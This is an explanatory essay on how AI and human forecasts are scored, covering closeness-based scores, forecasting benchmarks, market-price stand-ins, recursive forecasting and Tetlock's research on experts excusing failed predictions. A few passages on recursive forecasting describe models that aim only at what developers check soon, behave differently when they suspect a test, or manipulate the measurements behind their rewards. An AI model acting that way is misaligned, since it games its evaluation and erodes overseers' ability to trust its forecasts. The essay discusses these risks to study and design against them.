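The first two models both gave the law a 70% chance of passing by the end of June, so both would score 0.49 on the yes-or-no question for any miss. On the question about months, the first model loses 0.13 if the law passes in July and 0.58 if it is still pending at the end of August. It beats the second model if the law passes in July because it put 30% on July and August, but that choice increases its loss if the delay is long.

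The score still penalizes the missed deadline. Before dividing by four, the first model's July score is 0.51, and 0.49 of that is the full penalty for its forecast at the end-of-June threshold. The other thresholds add only 0.02, because the model's forecast was nearly right there. A forecaster that was certain of June also gets some credit, because June is next to July, but its penalty is about twice that of the model that allowed for a delay.

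A forecaster that gave only "70% by 30 June" cannot receive any of this credit afterwards, because it did not specify how the other 30% was divided among the remaining outcomes. The scorer also has to decide in advance the distance beyond which all misses score the same. In this example, a law that passes on 1 September counts the same as one that never passes. If scoring begins in July while the law is still pending, the month of passage is not yet known.

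The ranked probability score (RPS) can measure distance only on a scale written into the question. If a question asks in which month a bill will pass, a forecast that it would pass gets no credit for the bill coming within one vote of passing.

### Training a model to be close

Rewarding forecasts for how close they came might also help training, because a numerical outcome settles every threshold at once rather than the single one that a yes-or-no outcome settles. Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Forecasters*, tested such a reward on a task where outcomes arrive quickly. Their model reads the code of a GPU kernel, a small program that runs calculations on a graphics chip, and forecasts how much faster the kernel will run than a reference version by spreading probability over eight ordered bins. The researchers compare this forecast with the measured speed.

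They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with three different rewards. The first gave one point if the most probable bin was the right one. The second added a Brier term, which treats the eight bins as unrelated. The third instead added a term based on the CRPS (here the normalised RPS, because the forecasts are over bins). They tested the trained models on 480 kernels.

| Reward | Change in calibration error | Change in average error of predicted speed | Change in share of best speedup found |
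|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −0.031 | +0.118 | −1.29 points |
| Right bin plus Brier | −0.106 | +0.130 | +2.06 points |
| Right bin plus CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 | −1.05 points |

The last column shows how close a search would get to the fastest kernel if it tested only the model's highest-ranked candidates. The untrained model's result varied by almost four points between repeats, so the differences in that column may be noise. The Brier term improved calibration by much more than the variation between repeats. All three rewards made errors larger than before training, though the CRPS term increased them the least.

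This result is disappointing for advocates of scoring closeness, although the test was weak. The calibration measure counts a forecast one bin away as wrong, which favors the Brier term. The CRPS term also had little room to influence the reward. If the fourth of the eight bins is correct, a model that spreads its probability evenly already earns 0.90 of a possible 1 from the CRPS term, compared with 0.56 from the Brier term. The point for naming the exact bin probably outweighed most of the credit for closeness, which would explain why the CRPS version was so similar to the version trained on exact bins alone.

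### How two current evaluations score numbers

Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), a benchmark from the forecasting company FutureSearch, scores forecasts by how close they came to the outcome. It contains 2,386 questions that have already resolved, and the models research them in a frozen copy of the web so that they can't look up the answers. FutureSearch scores the 2,015 yes-or-no questions with the Brier score and the 371 numerical ones with a normalised RPS. It then averages the results into one pooled score, counting each numerical question three times because it considers numerical forecasts more informative. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, republishes the pooled score.

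These are the leading results from June to August 2026, where lower is better:

| Agent | Pooled | Yes-or-no | Numerical |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined system | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.136 | 0.150 |

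The order partly depends on the numerical questions. Muse Spark scores slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on yes-or-no questions and clearly worse on numerical ones. If every question counted once, the two would be tied at about 0.138. With numerical questions given triple weight, GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 0.004, which is still not statistically significant. The models also ran at different effort settings, with the Claude models and Muse Spark at a very high one, so the table isn't a clean comparison of the models themselves.

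Pooling also assumes that a score of 0.13 means about the same thing on both kinds of question. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an earlier analysis of forecasts on the platform, treated Brier scores and its version of the CRPS as roughly comparable, but its simple baseline forecast scored 0.25 on yes-or-no questions and 0.172 on continuous ones. The same score can therefore reflect quite different amounts of skill. The analysis also compared two ways of combining the platform's forecasts. One did better on yes-or-no questions and the other on continuous ones, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

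BTF-3 gives credit for closeness only on questions that ask for a number. FutureSearch looked at the questions on which Claude Opus 5 beat the other models by the most. Most were questions with a deadline on which Opus 5 had rightly leaned towards No, and these gave no credit for closeness.

Metaculus also asks bots for a full probability distribution on numerical questions in FutureEval, its forecasting benchmark, but the scoring rule is not sensitive to distance. Metaculus takes the logarithm of the height of the forecast's probability curve at the true value. It adds a thin uniform layer to every curve to prevent extreme scores. If the value falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes-or-no prediction of whether the value would fall outside it. The model leaderboard compares models essentially by the differences in their log scores.

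Under such a rule, all three forecasts for the wind farm would score the same, ln 0.6 = −0.51, because all three gave the correct band 60%. Supporters of the log score think that is right because only the probability given to the actual outcome should count. Closeness still helps indirectly, since a smooth probability curve centred on 3.1% is usually still high at 3.0%, while one centred on 9% is close to zero there.

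Both benchmarks collect information that a yes-or-no question would miss, and some evidence suggests that this information reveals differences in skill. Metaculus reports that professional forecasters tend to lead bots by more on numerical and multiple-choice questions than on yes-or-no ones. It suggests this may partly explain why the professionals' lead grew in early 2025, when the tournaments first included the numerical and multiple-choice kinds.

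## The case for provisional credit before the outcome is known

Scoring a forecast by how close it came gives more information than marking it right or wrong, but both methods have to wait for the outcome. A forecast about 2035 can't be scored until 2035 under either one. People who favour provisional credit think this wait is worse than scoring now against an imperfect stand-in, such as a market price or a later forecast.

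Even on a benchmark that is updated often, questions can take months or decades to resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench gives models 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half come from statistical series and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). One market question was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used two rounds from the autumn of 2025, and only about 100 of each round's 250 market questions had resolved by 10 April 2026, five months later. The market questions that *AIA Forecaster* (2025) took from the benchmark had resolution dates as late as 31 December 2050.

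Researchers can avoid the wait by choosing questions that resolve quickly, but then they have fewer questions to use. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes a benchmark of heavily traded Polymarket events that gives results in two or three days. A round may include fewer than 30 questions, and none can test a long-range forecast.

A scorer can give a prediction provisional credit and still compute the final score once the outcome is known. Provisional credit is therefore compatible with the method that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls the gold standard, which is to run a model on open questions and wait for the outcomes.

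### How traders get paid before the event

Prediction markets already let traders profit from a forecast before the outcome is known. Suppose a contract pays $1 if parliament passes a law by 30 June and nothing otherwise. In April, a trader who thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing buys the contract for 50 cents. If the price has risen to 60 cents by late May, the trader can sell it to someone else and keep the ten-cent profit, although parliament hasn't voted yet.

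The trader can profit early only if the price moves, and it moves mostly when news arrives. Suppose a committee votes on the law in May, and such votes match the final outcome 79% of the time. If the price starts at 50%, it will rise to 79% if the committee approves the law and fall to 21% if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the law has an 80% chance of passing should see a 67% chance of committee approval, and therefore expect an average price of about 60% after the vote.

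| News before the sale | Price after the news | Average price that the trader expects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Committee vote that is right 79% of the time | 79% or 21% | 60% |
| News that settles the question | 100% or 0% | 80% |

If no news arrives before the final vote, the trader can't expect to sell at a profit, however good the forecast was. Markets therefore pay good forecasters early only when information arrives gradually. Hearings, drafts and committee votes provide news about a proposed law, but there may be no useful news about an earthquake until it happens.

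### Scoring a model against the price

A scorer can imitate this arrangement, much as Levy did in training, by setting the penalty to (p − m)², where m is the market price on a chosen day.

Suppose a model believes an event is 80% likely when the market price is 50%, and it expects the price to be 60% on scoring day. If it is right about the price, the penalty is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for reporting 80% and zero for reporting 60%. In the committee example the price will be either 79% or 21%, but that uncertainty adds the same expected penalty to both reports, so reporting 60% is still better by 0.04.

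If the scorer waits for the outcome, the model's expected Brier score is 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 60%. The difference is again 0.04, but now the honest report of 80% scores better. Scoring against the price rewards the model for predicting the crowd's view. If no news is expected before scoring day, the model's best report is today's price, which it may be able to look up.

### How ForecastBench treated open questions

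*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score for its market questions. Every night, it scored each forecast on an open question by its squared distance from the platform's crowd forecast the day before. Once the question resolved, it scored the forecast again using the outcome. It scored forecasts on questions from statistical series only when the data became available.

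Karger and colleagues defended the provisional score by arguing that crowd forecasts tend to get closer to the truth as the resolution date approaches. Market prices do seem to improve, even over short periods. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared prices for 3,175 resolved questions on two dates about ten days apart. The Brier score improved from 0.0843 for the earlier prices to 0.0767 for the later ones.

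But the rule was generous to anyone who submitted the crowd's own forecast. If the crowd's forecast didn't change, the submission received a penalty of zero every night until the question resolved. A model could benefit from skipping a market question, because ForecastBench substituted the crowd forecast from the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want to give an advantage to forecasters who just collected prices from the market websites.

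This does limited harm on a leaderboard, because the outcome eventually replaces the provisional score. In training, however, the developer has already used that score to adjust the model by the time the outcome is known. A later reward can counteract the adjustment, but only after the model has spent months learning to agree with the crowd.

ForecastBench seems to have dropped the provisional score. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April 2026, Good Judgment describes a benchmark that scores questions as they resolve. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In August, Dominus recalculated the superforecasters' score on market questions from the 57 that had resolved and got 75.58. The published score was 75.6, which suggests that open questions no longer count.

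ForecastBench's main leaderboard still uses market prices, but now to measure how hard a question was. It subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date from the forecaster's Brier score. If the price was 60%, the forecast was 80% and the event happened, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12, where lower is better.

This adjustment subtracts the same amount whatever the forecaster reports, so it doesn't reward agreement with the crowd, and an honest report still gets the best expected score. It can change the ranking only when forecasters answered different questions, as Vaticinus Research shows in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026).

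### What copying the price earns

Even when forecasts are scored only on outcomes, a forecaster can score well by copying a good market price. Forecasters on the main leaderboard can see each question's market price from about ten days before the due date. Bastani and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 mostly repeated this price. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. At the time, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on market questions, ahead of several newer ones.

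Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by always submitting the displayed price. The leaderboard uses the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

On ForecastBench's index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. To convert adjusted scores to the index, ForecastBench first adds back the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster who could submit the market price from the due date for every question would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26. Copying the displayed prices gives 70.93, because they are older and slightly less accurate.

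| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own model runs, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the displayed price | 70.93 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The price was worth about 16 points to ForecastBench's own models, but they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged.

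Dominus then tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, on 423,396 resolved forecasts. After correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better. The test used the due-date price, which was ten days newer than the price the forecasters were shown, though Dominus describes the result as losing to the price they were given. The displayed price is a fairer comparison, and 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying it. Dominus writes under a pseudonym and states no affiliation, so readers can't tell whether the author has a stake in the result.

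Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. Both look significantly better than the market price if tested alone, and testing them alone is reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* named Cassi's as the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It also warned that the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation.

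Vaticinus Research, which builds forecasting systems, asked how much a forecast adds for someone who already knows the price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, leading models' forecasts improved the log score by only about 0.001, and newer models did no better than older ones. In the one round with published human forecasts, superforecasters improved the score by about 0.09.

These results partly support provisional credit based on the market price, since a price that hardly anyone beats is a good stand-in for the outcome. But they also show that such credit would be unfair to forecasters who are better than the market. On their 57 resolved questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. They did better because they disagreed with the market, and a score based on the price would have penalized those disagreements until the questions resolved.

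### What a better stand-in would need

The market price fails as a stand-in when the model knows something that traders don't. For any stand-in m, the expected penalty for reporting p is

(p − average of m)² + variance of m

where the average and variance are what the model expects when it makes the forecast. The honest report is therefore best when the model expects m to equal its own belief on average. This holds if m is an honest forecast by someone who knows everything the model knows and has learned more since.

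A later forecast by the same model could meet this condition. A model that forecast 80% in April should move to about 94% if the committee approves the law in May and about 52% if it doesn't. The committee has a 67% chance of approving it, so the later forecast averages 80%, and reporting 80% in April gets the best expected score. The later forecast also has a lower variance than the outcome, about 0.04 compared with 0.16 for an outcome coded 0 or 1, so the model might learn from fewer questions.

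### Recursive forecasting

In April 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published Arun's *Recursive forecasting*, which proposes using later forecasts in this way. The proposal mainly concerns models that try to do well only on what developers will check soon after the answer. Arun imagines a model in 2032 that makes excellent one-month forecasts but polished, unreliable three-month ones. During training, developers checked the one-month forecasts against real outcomes. They couldn't wait for the three-month outcomes, so they had another model judge how good those forecasts looked. The forecasting model may be able to make good three-month forecasts, but its training never gave it a reason to.

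Arun's remedy is to divide the long forecast into short ones. For an election on 7 November, the model first forecasts what it will say a month later, and it repeats this each month until the last forecast, which is about the election itself. With made-up forecasts that one candidate will win, and with the Brier score as the reward, the chain could look like this:

| Date | What the model forecasts | Forecast | What the scorer compares it with | Penalty |
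|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September forecast | 60% | 66%, its September forecast | 0.0036 |
| 7 September | Its October forecast | 66% | 75%, its October forecast | 0.0081 |
| 7 October | The election result | 75% | 100%, because the candidate won | 0.0625 |

The developer can reward the August forecast in September, two months before the election. If the candidate had lost, the October penalty would have been 0.5625, but the two earlier penalties would have stayed the same.

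The argument for honesty works backwards from the election. In October, the model gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief about the result. In September, it expects its October forecast to be honest, so its best prediction of that forecast is its current belief. The same reasoning applies in August. If the model expects to make a particular mistake later, it will then have a reason to avoid that mistake, provided it can recognise it. Arun would explain this to the model so that it knows why honest forecasts get the best expected score.

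### The link to temporal difference learning

Arun compares the proposal with temporal difference learning, an established family of reinforcement learning methods. These methods train a model to estimate how much reward will follow from its current situation. Instead of waiting for the final result, they adjust each estimate towards the next one:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimate in the current situation s, V(s′) is the estimate in the next situation, and r is any reward received in between. The discount γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and α sets the size of the adjustment. The election example has no reward between August and September (r = 0) and no discount (γ = 1). With α = 0.1, the August estimate moves from 60% to 60.6%, a tenth of the way towards September's 66%.

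Temporal difference learning is meant to make a model better at estimating, whereas Arun assumes the model can already forecast well and wants to give it a reason to do so. That incentive might work before any training if the model believes it will get the promised rewards.

### How biases build up along the chain

A chain of forecasts can also compound errors. If the model has too little information about elections, that limits the accuracy of the whole chain but affects the result only once. Errors build up when the model adds them at every step, as with a slight bias toward optimistic answers. At each step, the model is then predicting a later forecast that is already too optimistic, and it adds more optimism.

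Arun represents this by assuming that the model maximises its expected reward plus a small bonus, b × p, for reporting probability p. If the model's expected value for the next forecast is m, its best report under the Brier score is m + b/2. Each step adds another b/2, so the bias grows linearly with the length of the chain.

For the log score, the scorer uses m as a weight, and the reward is m ln p + (1 − m) ln(1 − p). The best report now satisfies

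p − m = b × p(1 − p)

Under the log score, each step multiplies a small probability by about 1 + b, which is why Arun says that the bias compounds exponentially. Even so, for the same small b, the log score keeps the forecast closer to the truth than the Brier score does. With b = 0.002 and a chain of 120 monthly forecasts over ten years, an event with a true probability of 1% ends up at 13% under the Brier score and about 1.3% under the log score. If the true probability is 50%, the results are 62% and about 56%.

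Training should reduce this kind of bias. If August's forecasts are consistently higher than September's, the developer can see the error in September and penalize it. But if every forecast in the chain reflects the same mistaken belief, consecutive forecasts can agree perfectly, and the developer then learns about the mistake only when the event resolves.

### When recursive forecasting could work

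*Recursive forecasting* proposes a method but reports no experiment. Arun says the method works only if the developer controls the rewards until the real outcome arrives, which is one reason Arun wouldn't rely on it to predict whether AI systems will seize control. The model must also be unable to tamper with the measurements or make its forecasts come true. Arun adds that developers shouldn't train another AI to score well on these forecasts, because that AI could learn to manipulate the measurements behind them.

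The model also has to expect the rewards to arrive. If it suspects it is in a test and nobody will come back in September, it may again write whatever looks good today. The method only helps with models that seek reward, so a model that mainly aims to please its users could keep telling them what they want to hear.

A LessWrong reader of Arun's post asked why developers shouldn't instead train on past events that the model doesn't know about, as Turtel and colleagues did. This looks like the better choice where it is possible, because it needs no stand-in for the outcome. The reader suggested using older collections of text to go back to about 2022, which would allow training on forecasts a few years ahead, but not ten. Recursive forecasting would be most useful beyond that range.

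### Markets that settle themselves

A chain of forecasts still needs an outcome at the end, but *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that works without one. The market is meant for questions that may never be settled, such as what effect a policy had, and for events in the distant future.

Forecasters take part one at a time. Each has some private information, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. When it closes, the organiser treats the last forecast as if it were the outcome. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much they moved the forecast towards the final one:

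payment = r ln(p/p₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

Here r is the final forecast, p is the forecaster's report and p₀ is the report just before it. Suppose a forecaster moves the market from 50% to 60%. The forecaster earns 0.10 if the final forecast is 80% and loses 0.06 if it is 40%. A forecaster who repeats the previous report always earns nothing.

Rewarding forecasters only for agreeing with each other wouldn't make them honest. If the other forecaster can't see the report, a forecaster does better by moving towards what everyone already believes, just as the model that believed 80% did best by reporting 60%. If the other forecaster can see it, the first has a reason to exaggerate, because confident agreement scores higher than uncertain agreement. Under the log score, agreement at 90% scores −0.33 and agreement at 70% scores −0.61. A forecaster might therefore overstate the evidence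 to make the other more certain.

Srinivasan and colleagues deal with both problems by putting enough people between each forecaster and the final one. If the last forecaster has many independent pieces of information, a single exaggerated report barely changes the final forecast. That forecast is also close to the truth, so guessing what the crowd believed earlier has little value. The forecasters nearest the end receive the flat fee because they don't have enough people after them.

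The number of people needed depends on their information. If each person has one clue that says either Yes or No and is right 80% of the time, the paper's formula requires six later clues. It requires more when clues can differ only slightly, because small lies are then harder to expose. To pay an average of 100 forecasters for accuracy and six a flat fee, the organiser would close the market with probability 1/106 after each report, which would give each forecaster a 94% chance of being paid for accuracy.

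### What the honesty result assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports honestly, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly too. The proof needs five assumptions:

- Forecasters are perfectly rational and don't mind risk, and they all know this about each other.
- They started with the same beliefs before receiving their private information.
- Different pieces of private information lead to different forecasts, so later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
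- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing more about another's.
- Every piece of information is at least slightly useful, and none is overwhelmingly strong.

The fourth assumption would be hard to meet with AI forecasters. Twenty copies of one model may well start with the same beliefs, as the second assumption requires. But if they all read the same misleading article, they will make the same mistake, and the final forecaster will count one piece of evidence 20 times. A developer could give the copies different sources, but they would still share the habits they learned in training.

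Honest reporting also isn't the only stable arrangement. Everyone could submit the same forecast regardless of what they know, but the payments would then be zero. They could also all swap Yes and No, reporting 20% when they believe 80%. The payments would be the same as for honest forecasts, because no outcome shows that the labels are reversed. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this swap less plausible than honesty. That seems right for people who read the question and answer it separately, but it is less reassuring for models that a developer trains together on these payments alone.

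The paper contains no experiment and names empirical tests as the most important next step. It says researchers have done only limited testing of related methods for rewarding people without a known answer, with mixed results. An organiser can test the paper's design on ordinary questions by paying forecasters according to the final forecast and later checking that forecast against the outcome. A self-resolving market on a question about 2035 could pay its forecasters today, but the payments would reward agreement with the best guess now available, even if that guess turned out to be wrong.

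## The case for crediting "almost right" after the fact

Some people would let a judge decide after the event whether a failed forecast deserves some credit, based on what happened and the forecaster's explanation. For example, if parliament rejects a law by one vote because a supporter's train was late, the judge might code the outcome as 0.5 instead of 0.

Crediting a prediction as "almost right" after the fact can be reasonable, though it often invites excuses. Outcomes depend partly on luck, written criteria sometimes measure the wrong thing, and the official answer is occasionally false.

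### Luck in a short record

Luck averages out under strict scoring, as its defenders say, but only over many questions. Suppose every event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first forecaster's Brier score is better by only 0.01 on average. On any single question, the first is ahead by 0.07 if the event happens and behind by 0.13 if it doesn't. Over five questions, the worse forecaster gets the better score 47% of the time. It takes about 340 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error.

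A specialist in Soviet politics may make five really important forecasts in a career. A developer can put 340 questions to a language model in an afternoon, but there are few wars on which to test how well it predicts wars. When records are this short, a judge who could reliably tell bad luck from bad judgement would add information that the outcomes don't contain.

### Errors in the answer key

An answer that first seems wrong can prove right when the answer key is rechecked. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished physics research problems and compared their numerical answers with solutions from the experts who had contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have got several wrong. The researchers consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution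 in every such case, and it finished with 49 out of 50.

After the final runs, they also found that two of the problems didn't fully specify the conventions the answer depended on. They wrote the grading key to accept the choices the agents had made.

However, the researchers replaced a false answer with a true one rather than giving Astra 0.6 of a point for a nearly correct answer. Another physicist can check the replacement by redoing the calculation. Strict scorers can accept this kind of correction and would want the same in forecasting if the person or program resolving a question had misread the news. Chandra and colleagues were also wary of discretion. They could have had a language model decide whether an agent's formula was equivalent to the expert's, but they thought this would introduce errors, so they asked for numbers instead.

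If researchers recheck only the answers that a model seems to have got wrong, corrections can raise its score but never lower it. A fair audit would also recheck some of the answers marked correct.

### When the wording misfires

Forecasting questions can be hard to resolve even when everyone agrees on the facts. In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket question on an Iran peace deal was in dispute. The contract required a "permanent" peace, but the parties had reached an interim agreement (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

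Suppose one forecaster expected the talks to succeed and gave the deal 80%, while another expected more fighting and gave it 5%. If the question resolves No, the first gets a Brier score of 0.64 and the second 0.0025, even though the first understood much better what was about to happen. A judge could correct this by giving the first forecaster partial credit, and it seems unfair not to.

But a third forecaster may have foreseen the interim agreement and said 5% because the question specified "permanent". This was the best forecast of the three, and a generous ruling would penalize it most. The judge can't tell the second forecaster from the third from the 5% alone. Their written reasoning might help, but then the score would depend on how well they explained themselves.

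The choice of judge matters too. Polymarket sends disputed questions to a vote among holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA. Holders with more tokens get more votes, and voters can have bets on the question they are deciding. A developer training a model could find a more neutral judge, but even under strict scoring, somebody has to decide what "permanent" means. If the wording is too unclear to settle, the scorer can annul the question. Strict scorers would let the judge choose only Yes, No or annulment, which leaves much less room for a sympathetic ruling than a scale from 0 to 1.

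The question writer can also avoid much of the problem by asking separate questions about an interim agreement and a permanent one. The first forecaster could then earn credit on one question while losing on the other, without any appeal.

### What experts said after they were wrong

Tetlock studied how experts explain their failed forecasts in *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998). In the late 1980s he had asked specialists to forecast politics in the Soviet Union and South Africa, and he also collected forecasts about whether Canada would stay united. Once the results were known, he asked the specialists how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened and how confident they still were in their understanding of the situation.

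In 1988, some specialists on the Soviet Union predicted that the Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Instead, the Soviet Union broke up. Many of these specialists argued that their prediction had nearly come true in August 1991, when hardliners tried and failed to seize power. Specialists who had expected white minority rule to survive in South Africa said it might well have done so without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

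On the Soviet question, forecasters who had been wrong rated their agreement with "it almost happened" at 7.0 on average, compared with 4.1 for those who had been right. Both groups were experts looking at the same few years of history, so a judge relying on expert opinion would have reached quite different conclusions about how close the event came, depending on which group the judge asked.

The experts who were wrong also remained nearly as confident in their reading of events as those who were right, at 6.5 compared with 6.8. In a related 1999 paper, Tetlock found that the experts who defended their failed forecasts most strongly tended not to lower their confidence, while those who made little use of the defences did. Experts who were more confident to begin with were also more likely to defend themselves.

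Experts also commonly said their forecast was wrong only about timing. They accepted that the event hadn't happened by the deadline but maintained that it was still coming. The problem is that this defence can be used indefinitely. Someone who expected Quebec to leave Canada in the 1990s can still say, three decades later, that it eventually will.

Quebec is the exception among the close calls. In the referendum of October 1995, 49.4% voted for sovereignty and 50.6% against. Forecasters who had predicted a break-up didn't need a story about what might have happened, because the official count showed everyone, whatever they had predicted, how close the vote was.

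### Why the defences can be valid

Tetlock cautioned against treating every such defence as an excuse, since any of them might be correct in a given case. His later chapter, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (2002), raises the question of how rational these defences are. Probability theory gives one reason to take them seriously.

Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory under which the hardliners have a 90% chance of taking control. The only rival theory gives them 30%. When they don't take control, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, lowers the expert's confidence to

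(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

But the expert also knows that a coup was attempted and failed. Suppose that, if the hardliners don't take control, a failed coup is three times as likely under the expert's theory as under the rival theory. The expert's confidence should then be 63%. The near miss is evidence for the theory, and an expert who mentions it is reasoning well.

This helps the theory more than it helps the forecast. The expert gave a 90% probability to something that didn't happen, and the forecast's score should reflect that. A judge who raises the score because the theory still looks plausible is rating the theory instead of the forecast. The theory's plausibility may be more useful to someone choosing which expert to consult next, which is a good reason to read experts' explanations but not to change their scores.

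### "I was not almost wrong"

If a forecast that failed by one vote deserves extra credit, then one that succeeded by one vote should lose some credit, though few forecasters ask for this.

In the other half of the 1998 research, Tetlock gave experts stories about how history might have gone differently. Some of the experts believed that whenever one state threatens to become too powerful, others combine to stop it, so Hitler was bound to lose. Tetlock asked them about the idea that Germany would have won the Battle of Britain if Göring had kept attacking British airfields and radar stations. Experts committed to the theory were more sceptical of such stories than other experts. They most often accepted that events could have gone differently for a while but denied that this would have changed the overall result.

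Experts who scored high on need for closure (a liking for simple explanations and quick, firm conclusions) were the most likely to reject near misses that threatened their theories and the most likely to accept near misses that rescued their forecasts. According to Collins's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts in the book often described their own failures as near misses, but almost none of them said that a rival's failed prediction should be excused in the same way.

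A judge can avoid the worst of this by rating how close each outcome was without seeing the forecasts, and by giving less weight to narrow successes as well as narrow failures. Adjusting only for narrow failures would also reward exaggerated forecasts.

### Giving the experts their credit

*Expert Political Judgment* reports a much larger study, in which Tetlock collected forecasts for nearly 20 years. Experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Growth of 3.3% would have been a near miss for anyone who favoured the middle range.

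Tetlock divided the experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" applied one big idea to everything, while "foxes" drew on many smaller ideas and doubted grand theories. The foxes were better forecasters. On one of the book's measures, which the blog post *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reproduces, foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025 (higher is better). Giving each outcome the same probability would have scored −0.01, which is better than the hedgehogs did.

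The hedgehogs raised many objections to this result, and Tetlock tested them. He handled near misses with what he called fuzzy-set adjustments. In ordinary scoring an event either happened or didn't, but fuzzy-set theory allows something to belong partly to a category. Tetlock could therefore count a predicted event as having partly happened when the expert claimed it nearly had.

According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*, the adjustment helped hedgehogs catch up because they had more misses to claim credit for, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap.

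In a made-up example, two forecasters each predict 100 events, of which 60 happen. The bold one always says 90% and the cautious one always says 70%. The scorer then recodes some of the 40 misses.

| Credit for misses | Bold forecaster's Brier score | Cautious forecaster's Brier score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.330 | 0.250 | 0.080 |
| Every miss counts as 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.040 |
| Every miss counts as 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |
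| Half the misses count as 1 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0 |

Both forecasters gain, but the bold one gains more, because the penalty for a miss is larger at 90% than at 70%. To make their scores equal, the scorer has to treat every failed prediction as half true. If only half the misses have a believable excuse, the scorer has to count each of those as fully true.

Tetlock tried other adjustments too. LeCompte reports that adjusting for question difficulty helped both groups, so the hedgehogs didn't catch up. No reasonable bonus for bold predictions that came true made up for the bold ones that failed. Foxes and hedgehogs also disputed the official answers about equally often, so allowing for these disputes didn't help the hedgehogs catch up either.

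This is good evidence that near misses didn't explain the hedgehogs' poor record, but it doesn't prove that every claimed near miss was false. Tetlock compared two large groups, and an individual hedgehog may have been very unlucky.

The excuses also seem to have hindered learning. When a forecast failed, hedgehogs changed their confidence in their theories by 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem prescribed, and foxes by 59%. In the Soviet example without the coup, confidence should fall from 80% to 36%. An expert who made 19% of that change would still be 72% sure, and one who made 59% of it would be 54% sure. When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs made 80% of the prescribed change, far more than after failures, and foxes made 60%, about the same.

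### Whether a better judge would help

One might hope to solve the problem by appointing open-minded judges. Another of Tetlock's experiments suggests that this could backfire.

To decide how close an event came to happening, a judge has to imagine how it could have happened. Tetlock asked experts to do something similar when he gave them detailed scenarios about whether Canada would break up, which varied the election results, referendum results and economic conditions. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to 1, as they should. Afterward, Collins reports, their probabilities for the detailed scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible when the experts looked at it closely, especially to the foxes.

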